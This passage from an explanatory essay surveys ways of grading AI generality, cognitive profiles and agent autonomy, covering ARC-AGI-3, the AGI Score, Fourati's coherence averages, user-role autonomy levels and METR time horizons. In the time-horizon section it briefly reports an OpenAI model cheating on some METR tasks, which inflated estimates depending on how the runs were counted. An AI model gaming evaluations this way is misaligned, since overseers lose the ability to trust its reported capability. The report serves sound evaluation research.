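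The scale doesn't specify how well an agent must perform, so "operate successfully" could mean performing as well as a beginner or as well as a professional. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote passable essays, programs and translations, so it was broad by a beginner's standard, but it would probably have dropped a grade or more if each domain had required performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. It makes sense to report the performance levels from Morris and colleagues together with the grades of breadth from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example "G.3 at the Competent level".

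To classify the coding agent, a judge first sets a performance standard, such as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and lists the tasks on which the agent reaches it. The list might contain only repairing Python programs, repairing Java programs and writing tests. These tasks share a structure and a type of objective, so they form one domain and the agent is narrow, at G.2. If the agent can also write a tactful letter to the overcharged customers and work out whether the shop should lease or buy its van, it is at G.3, because these tasks need different abilities and have different standards of success.

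It can be debatable whether an agent works in one domain or two. An agent that writes tax software, for example, has to know some tax law. A judge can test whether tax law is a second domain by asking the agent for tax advice that involves no programming. If the advice is good, tax law counts, but if the agent can use the knowledge only in code, it probably doesn't. The judge should publish the list of tasks and how they were grouped along with the grade, so that someone who would group them differently can see how the grade would change.

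The axes of published matrices can measure different things. *OS-MAP* (2025) sorts agents that operate computers by depth and breadth, and links its matrix to the earlier work on AGI. But its "performance" axis measures how independently of people an agent can work, not how it compares with skilled adults, so a high row in one matrix doesn't imply a high row in the other.

### Universal intelligence

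A judge who groups tasks by hand can always be accused of choosing convenient groups. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this choice by including every task. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They think breadth matters because it is one of the main differences between people and many AI systems. If the rules of chess changed, the world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

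Their formula turns that sentence into a number, Υ, for an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed and done so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. The reward defines the goal, so chess and driving are both environments.
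- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will usually do.
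- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with each additional bit of complexity.

The set E of environments is infinite, so its members can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we think the person who answers 10 is more intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that similarly assume the simpler pattern score higher.

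An example with only five environments shows how the sum favours breadth. One environment has a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and each of the others has a complexity of 4 bits and a weight of 1/16. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/8, or 0.125. A generalist that gets 0.6 of the full reward in every environment does worse than the specialist in the simplest one but scores higher overall, with 0.6 × (1/8 + 4/16) = 0.225.

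Nobody can carry out the real calculation, because there are infinitely many environments and K can't be computed in general. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces some output, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these run for a very long time, and no method can determine in every case whether a program will eventually stop. Hutter also described an ideal general agent, AIXI, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note is also uncomputable and serves mainly as a theoretical benchmark.

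The weights also depend on the programming language (strictly, the reference machine) used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable choices. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 10 bits could change the weight by a factor of up to 1,024. In practice, a tester also has to pick a finite sample of environments, and so still makes the choice that the formula was supposed to remove.

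### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, even across many tasks. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, he argued, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it generalises. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the scope of tasks, the knowledge the system started with, the experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before.

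If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, provided that nobody built card strategy into it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency in learning, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, because an engineer who learns slowly but can do a hundred different things well is still general in a sense that matters to an employer.

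The current test of Chollet's idea is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games that Astra played. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, were static puzzles in which a solver worked out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the interactive format also requires a solver to explore, plan, remember and work out the goal.

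Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) uses a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts through some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, gravity, and the understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make winning by luck unlikely, the designers ran a million steps of random play and required that it beat no level after the tutorial.

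The score depends on how many actions the AI takes, including those spent exploring. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the designers ranked those who finished a level by how few actions they needed. The human baseline is the upper-median player, for example the third of five. If that person needed h actions and the AI needed a, the AI's score for the level is (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for beating the person. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

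Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck receives 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on each of those three levels, it receives 10%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. By September, Astra had closed most of the gap.

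The test is a good measure of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game, but it doesn't cover everything in Chollet's definition. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at great length before each move without losing points. The foundation calls this choice "opinionated" and reports the cost of each run separately. Every task is also a grid game, so a system could learn all of them as fast as a person and still be unable to draft a letter. Since each game is meant to be new, a player that forgets everything between games can get full marks, which is why Astra's failure to keep its shorthand didn't hurt its score. ARC-AGI-3 can show whether a system copes with novelty, but we still have to count the domains in which it can work.

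### A general model with narrow permissions

Suppose a shop replaces its scripted refund bot with an agent built on a leading general model. The harness gives the agent tools to look up an order, confirm that a returned item has arrived and pay refunds of up to $100. The model could also write software, plan a holiday or explain a contract. Is the refund agent narrow or general?

The two frameworks differ on how much deployment should count. Morris and colleagues rate a system by its potential rather than its deployment, so that legal and social obstacles don't affect the rating. On that principle, the model remains general even if its owner uses it only for refunds. They do recognise that a system may perform below its potential in practice. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in use, because most users couldn't write prompts that brought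 out its best work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give deployment more weight, because they think the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and the tools that developers attach to it.

We are classifying the model together with its harness and permissions, so the refund agent is narrow, because it can pursue goals in only one domain. But recording only that would be seriously misleading, because it would make the agent look like AlphaGo. Engineers would have to build a different system to make AlphaGo useful in an office, whereas the refund agent would only have to be connected to more tools, which might take an afternoon and need no training. The record should therefore give two grades, perhaps "G.2 as deployed, on a model that reaches G.3 with a general set of tools".

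Which grade matters more depends on the decision. If the harness enforces the limits, a manager needs the deployed grade to estimate what the agent could do to today's accounts. A security team needs the other grade to work out what would happen if an attacker or a careless colleague widened the permissions.

The list of tools is worth checking closely, because a single broad tool can undo narrow permissions. If the developer lets the refund agent run any command on the shop's server, perhaps because that was the easiest way to look up orders, the agent can do far more than pay refunds, regardless of how the product is described. The agent may also be able to talk about things unrelated to its job, such as by writing a poem about a broken kettle when a customer asks for one. That shows some of the model's breadth, but it doesn't make the deployed agent general, because the poem changes nothing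 outside the chat.

### How breadth gets overstated

Long lists of tasks often make a system look broader than it is. An agent that has corrected discount errors in the software of 100 shops has shown only one ability. ARC-AGI-3 faced the same problem, since two games can look different but need the same solution. Its designers checked whether a single program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose each separate solution takes 200 lines. If one program of 200 lines or fewer handles both games, they are probably too similar to count as two. Most real tasks don't have such tidy solutions, but we can still ask how much of what the agent needs for one task it would also need for the other.

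An average score can hide a complete failure. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and stayed at 0% in another. A reader who saw only the average, about 49%, would wrongly conclude that the system was moderately good at both. Any total can mislead in this way, including the single AGI Score that *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses to combine breadth and depth.

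*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes dividing tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and taking an agent's worst result in each. The agent must pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level, so its strengths can't make up for a missing ability. An agent with 95% in nine families and 5% in the tenth averages 86%, but it fails any level that requires more than 5% in each. This rule may be too strict as a test of generality, because one badly designed test could disqualify a very broad system, and few people would pass every threshold. For an AGI agent, which by definition has gaps, it makes more sense to publish the result for each domain and draw attention to the lowest.

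A high score also proves little about breadth if the system was trained for the test. Keeping the questions private doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether deliberately or not. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This strongly suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training.

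ARC-AGI-3 therefore keeps most of its games private. It has 25 public games, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), and 110 private games that are deliberately different from them. The foundation never includes results from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. A shop owner can similarly test a coding agent on faults from the shop's unpublished records, then give it a job that its seller never advertised.

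## Finding which human abilities an agent has and lacks

An agent can work in several domains and still lack an ability that nearly every adult has. Suppose the shop owner tells the coding agent on Monday that trade customers don't pay for delivery, and on Friday the agent writes code that charges them for it. A tester can't tell from the mistake alone which ability is missing. The agent may have no record of Monday's instruction, or it may have misread the record. Narrower tests can separate these explanations. Their results form a cognitive profile, a separate score for each ability on a list, so the tester must first choose the list.

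### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The list of human abilities with the most research behind it comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It draws on over a century of factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but don't necessarily have large vocabularies, the two repetition tests probably depend on one shared ability and vocabulary on another.

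CHC arranges abilities in three layers (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a set of examples. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and processing speed. The top layer is a single factor called g, for general intelligence, which is included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

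A single IQ score is useful for people because their abilities are correlated. AlphaGo's skill at Go, by contrast, could not be used to predict its other abilities.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, applies CHC to machines. One co-author, Kevin McGrew, is a psychologist who helped develop the theory. The paper defines an AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has. It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each and calls the total the AGI Score. Hendrycks and his co-authors weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

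The table gives one sample task for each domain and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain (10 points each) | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Supply the letter missing from "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags of them | 4 | 10 |
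| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper would know that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
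| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Scores can vary as much within a domain as between domains. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what someone else knows or believes), half marks for finding rules behind examples, and no marks for adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the player isn't told the rule and learns only whether each choice was right. GPT-5's three points for speed all came from reading, writing and arithmetic.

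These figures count points for tasks passed, so GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for visual processing doesn't mean that it sees better than 40% of people. A score of 100% would represent a highly proficient person who had mastered every domain, and many people with degrees would probably score lower. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect people to grade by hand from task descriptions, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

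The table dates from 2025, and some of the gaps it shows have probably narrowed a great deal. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models from earlier in 2026 scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions. GPT-5's zero for adaptation is therefore little evidence about Astra.

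Long-term memory storage shows less sign of change. *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester classify Astra as an early form of AGI. But even they acknowledge that the learning they observed was confined to a single session.

### How an average hides a missing ability

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage has an AGI Score of 90%, but it could give a client excellent advice in the morning and not know the next day who the client was. Hendrycks and his co-authors use this case to warn against relying on their total score alone. They compare the gap to amnesia and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the score.

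Fourati tries to fix the total instead. The plain average lets a strength make up for a weakness point for point. He replaces it with a family of averages in which a number p controls how much a strength can compensate:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, written as fractions of 1. When p = 1, Mₚ is the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula has to be replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati's coherence score is the average value of Mₚ as p runs from 1 down to −1. A score of zero would make the formula undefined when p is negative, so he replaces zeros with 0.000001.

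For the forgetful system, the geometric mean is (1⁹ × 0.000001)^(1/10), or about 0.25. The table compares this system with one that scores 70% in every domain.

| Summary | Nine domains at 100%, memory storage at 0% | All ten domains at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | about 25% | 70% |
| Harmonic mean | almost 0% | 70% |
| Coherence score | about 38% | 70% |

On this measure, the balanced system is far ahead. GPT-4 gets a coherence score of 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's plain average as 58%, a point higher than the original.)

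The coherence score exposes a gap better than the plain average does, but its exact value means little. The value depends partly on the tiny number that stands in for zero. If Fourati had used 0.001, the forgetful system's geometric mean would be 50% rather than 25%. The value also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% in reasoning, but only 19% when Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the parts of that domain, because one part is zero. He points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version reached about 18%, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

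Fourati himself accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and suggests reporting both kinds of average.

How much a missing ability should count against a system depends on the job. A lack of long-term memory hardly matters in a system that translates one document at a time, but it would be a serious fault in one that does bookkeeping. Only a profile of the system's abilities is useful to buyers for both jobs.

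### Notes and search in place of memory

Developers often work around a missing ability by using one the system has. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are.

Their main example is the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at one time. A developer can fill it with a shop's entire program or the record of a long job, and the model will work as though it remembered all of it. In CHC terms, the model is using working memory in place of long-term storage. This is expensive, and too much text can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and his co-authors argued in 2025 that the method fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That claim now needs some qualification, because Astra has worked on single jobs for days, but finishing a long job doesn't show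 that an agent will remember it when the next one starts.

Search tools similarly stand in for reliable recall. A model that relies on its weights may invent a South African campaign for Napoleon, while one with a search tool can look up where he fought. Search covers up two weaknesses, but it makes up for one much better than the other. It helps when the model can't reliably retrieve a public fact from its training, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experiences, and no public web page records what the shop owner said on Monday. A developer can connect the search tool to private documents, but someone or something still has to write down Monday's instruction.

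The missing ability is continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills during use and keeping them without losing old ones. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the 2025 scores, describes progress on long-term storage as effectively zero. Retraining a model after every job can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest adding a small module whose weights keep changing with experience.

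Most developers have instead stored memories outside the model. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that organise past experiences and retrieve the relevant ones later. It finds that these systems substantially improve retention but still keep memory largely outside the model. Because the survey relies on published research, some of it several years old, it is better evidence about the usual design than about the limits of the newest products.

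People disagree about how long the remaining gaps will last. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that closing them will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the AGI Score, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and a system can't reach 95% without earning at least half of them, so his forecast implies substantial progress on memory, not just in domains where models are already strong.

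### Whether an aided ability counts

There is a good case for counting what a system can do with aids such as notes and search engines, since people use them too. We still credit an accountant with knowing tax law if she checks the rates before filing a return.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. The DeepMind researchers add that the human brain also consists of specialised, connected systems. They judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so a notes file counts if it works.

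They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A tool can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. They say the people whose scores provide the comparison should at least have the same tools.

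Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much an agent's score can depend on the kind of aid it gets. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. According to Diario TI, the first setup let Astra keep notes that it chose to write, while the second also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Notes alone were evidently a poor substitute for preserved reasoning, at least in these games.

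When we classify a model together with its harness, an aid that comes with the system should count. The profile should still name the aid and give the score without it, because the owner may change the harness or the notes may fail. It should also show which parts of memory the aid replaces. DeepMind's list divides memory into several kinds, which suggest separate tests for the coding agent:

- **Facts:** On Friday, does it know which customers don't pay for delivery?
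- **Events:** Can it report what the owner decided on Monday, and in what order?
- **Skills:** Does it need fewer steps for the tenth repair of the same kind than for the first?
- **Plans:** If the owner asks in October for a price change on 1 January, does it make the change without a reminder?
- **Forgetting:** After the owner withdraws the delivery rule, does it stop applying it?

A notes file will probably help an agent most with facts and events. It is less likely to give the agent the skills people gain from practice, partly because people often can't put such skills into words. The test of forgetting is harder than it looks, because a system can have the correction in its notes and still act on something it inferred from the old rule. Akinrele and colleagues describe a benchmark called Belief-R, on which many models had trouble revising conclusions when new information arrived.

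### Other lists of abilities

The DeepMind framework also has ten headings, but they differ from the AGI Score's. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

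Akinrele and colleagues use five dimensions and concentrate on what current systems do badly. The lists divide up some abilities very differently:

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Akinrele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and learning | Three of ten domains | Two of ten faculties | Persistent state modelling; learning and adaptation |
| Planning and pursuing goals | Planning is worth 1 point in 100 | Part of executive functions | Goal-directed autonomy |
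| Monitoring one's own thinking | No separate domain | Metacognition | Self-monitoring and control |
| Understanding other people | Spread over several domains | Social cognition | No separate dimension |
| Speed | One of ten domains | Measured separately, across all faculties | No separate dimension |

The AGI Score's low weight on planning is a serious drawback when assessing an agent. A system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99%, although it would struggle to finish the invoice repair. Akinrele and colleagues emphasise goals much more, but their list of common weaknesses leaves little room to record what a system does well. Of the three, the DeepMind list is the best starting point for an agent, and the more detailed CHC tasks can supplement it where they fit.

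DeepMind also proposes a clearer comparison with people, in which testers would give a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools as the system. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system that beats 95% of them at reasoning but only 20% at learning would have a significant weakness in learning, whatever its average. Testers would also report how uncertain each score is, partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

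So far this is mostly a plan. The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* belong to three hypothetical systems, and the researchers acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the paper in March 2026, it also launched a public competition to create the missing tests.

### Whether human tests suit machines

Psychologists developed and checked CHC tests on people, and the same test may measure something else in a machine. GPT-4, for example, got no marks for recognising letters but full marks for writing. A child who can't supply the missing letter in "do_r" is unlikely to write a clear paragraph, but GPT-4 could. It has trouble with letters because it receives text as tokens, which are often whole words, and has no direct access to the letters inside them. Its low mark reflects a real weakness with letters,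 while the same mark in a child would suggest a wider difficulty with reading and writing.

A high score can mislead in the same way. Repeating a list of words is hard for people because they have to hold it in mind, but a language model has the list in its context window throughout, so the task is closer to copying from a page.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply to part of this objection. They test narrow abilities separately, so a system is less likely to pass by using a different strength. They usually treat success on any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rewording questions to catch systems trained on the answers. DeepMind's researchers reply that their list describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and they recommend testing each faculty with several kinds of task.

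These replies are enough to support a claim that a system can or can't do a certain kind of task. They don't justify the further conclusions that psychologists draw about people, such as expecting someone who does well on one memory test to do well on others. Those conclusions rest on correlations found among people, which researchers would have to establish again for machines. Correlations among machines could also mislead, because research cited by Hendrycks and his co-authors found that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used in training. Larger models might therefore do better on two tests that have no ability in common, just as older children are both taller and better at reading. DeepMind's researchers accept that the link between the faculties they list and practical work still needs evidence, and they want developers to test systems on the actual job as well.

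A profile also has to distinguish a missing ability from an untested one. Diario TI describes a review of Astra by the AGI Society that separates direct tests of the model from estimates, results for earlier systems, and abilities with no comparable test. If the coding agent's harness can't accept sound, the agent as deployed lacks hearing. If the harness can accept sound but nobody has tested the agent with a recording, the profile should list hearing as "not tested".

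## Measuring how long and how independently an agent can work

A cognitive profile doesn't show how much of a job an agent can finish before someone has to step in. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's direction or approval. It needs two entries in the record, one for what the system can do alone and one for what its operator allows it to do alone.

An agent's ability to work alone can be greater or less than its freedom to do so. An agent that could repair an invoicing program overnight has little autonomy in practice if it must ask before opening each file. A much weaker agent with free use of a shop's bank account has a lot of autonomy, and will probably waste money. A seller who calls a product "fully autonomous" may mean only that it runs without supervision.

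*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grades instead rate an agent's capacity to act without external direction, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.

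### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate all five with the same request, in which a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at every level.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
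|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans the research and drives it |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data and can take over any part |
| 3: Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking which areas to explore further | Comments and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
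| 4: Approver | Chooses the sources, data and format, and asks only for passwords or for consent | Says in advance which actions need approval, then deals with those |
| 5: Observer | Works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Users who act as consultants or approvers both answer the agent's questions, but consultants have more influence. An agent might ask a consultant what they want from the final report, whereas it would propose a bulleted document to an approver and wait for a yes. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention. For example, a shop owner who approves forty requests a day without opening a file is effectively an observer.

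The user in this scheme can also be another AI. An agent that consults a second agent at every step is only at level 3, even if no person ever sees the work. Judging how much control humans have therefore also requires knowing whether the user is a person or an AI.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. This is sensible as a general rule, but the level is only a rough guide to danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

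Whether an agent counts as "fully autonomous" depends on the scale, because different scales measure different kinds of independence. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels from 1990: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing its own objectives. An agent that works unattended for a month toward its owner's goal could reach the top level in Feng and colleagues' scheme but only the middle level in this one.

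Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it falls short, a standby user first gives approvals, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the coding agent completes six out of ten repairs alone. With someone to supply passwords and approve changes, it completes nine, so it needs an approver.

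This procedure doesn't quite measure autonomy as they define it. Their definition makes autonomy a matter of design, but the least help an agent needs to succeed depends heavily on its ability. The result is still a useful estimate of what the system can do alone. The harness and its permissions show what the operator allows it to do.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The most widely used measure of how long a job an agent can handle comes from METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The calculation has four steps:

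1. People with the relevant skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a person.
2. The AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time for the task.
4. The point where the curve falls to 50% gives the 50% time horizon, and the point where it falls to 80% gives the 80% time horizon.

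The fitted curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. In ordinary hours, it has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p(t) is 1/2), and k controls how quickly p(t) falls as tasks get longer.

Time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people 16 hours in only one. Mollick reported that GPT-6 Astra worked on one job for days, but that doesn't give its time horizon, because nobody timed skilled people on the same job.

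The length of task an agent can complete alone depends heavily on the success rate required. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80% horizon is only 3 hours 6 minutes. By these estimates, it can do an eight-hour job alone if a 50% success rate is enough, but not if the owner requires 80%.

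If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two figures imply a k of about 0.84. On the resulting curve, the model has a 76% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 64% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The longest task it could complete with 95% reliability would take about half an hour. That last figure is an extrapolation, and a few badly designed short tasks could change it a great deal, but it suggests why an agent with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable at work.

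The success rate an agent needs depends on how easily someone can catch its failures. If reliable tests can reject a bad repair in a minute, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. Even 80% is too low for an agent that pays suppliers.

### Why the longest time horizons are unreliable

The reliability of a time horizon estimate depends on the test tasks of about that length. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its success rate hasn't yet fallen to 50%, so the time horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the data.

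Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks, and the tester has no tasks longer than that. A curve of METR's form through those two points reaches 50% at about 30 hours. If a few more successes raised the 16-hour rate to 70%, the estimate would triple to about 91 hours.

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Counting a run with cheating as a failure lowers the estimate, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out bases the estimate on the remaining runs. METR did not consider the figures robust.

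The strictest count seems right for deciding whether to trust an agent with a job, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the job. But strict counting doesn't make up for a shortage of long tasks. METR doesn't appear to have published a new time horizon since June, so GPT-6 Astra has no comparable figure.

### How often people step in

Researchers measure time horizons by having agents work alone on tasks with a clear end. In ordinary work, people can step in when an agent is going wrong, and a success rate that doesn't account for this help overstates the agent's independence.

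OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, meaning a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of its agents' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). If the agents had succeeded on 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI reported the intervention rate about its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate it.

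Not every intervention is a failure, so a good record separates questions that only the user could answer from rescues, in which a person had to notice and correct a mistake. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models were asked to build the same job-hunting website for someone changing career. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. The question added an intervention, but it kept Astra from building a whole site on a guess.

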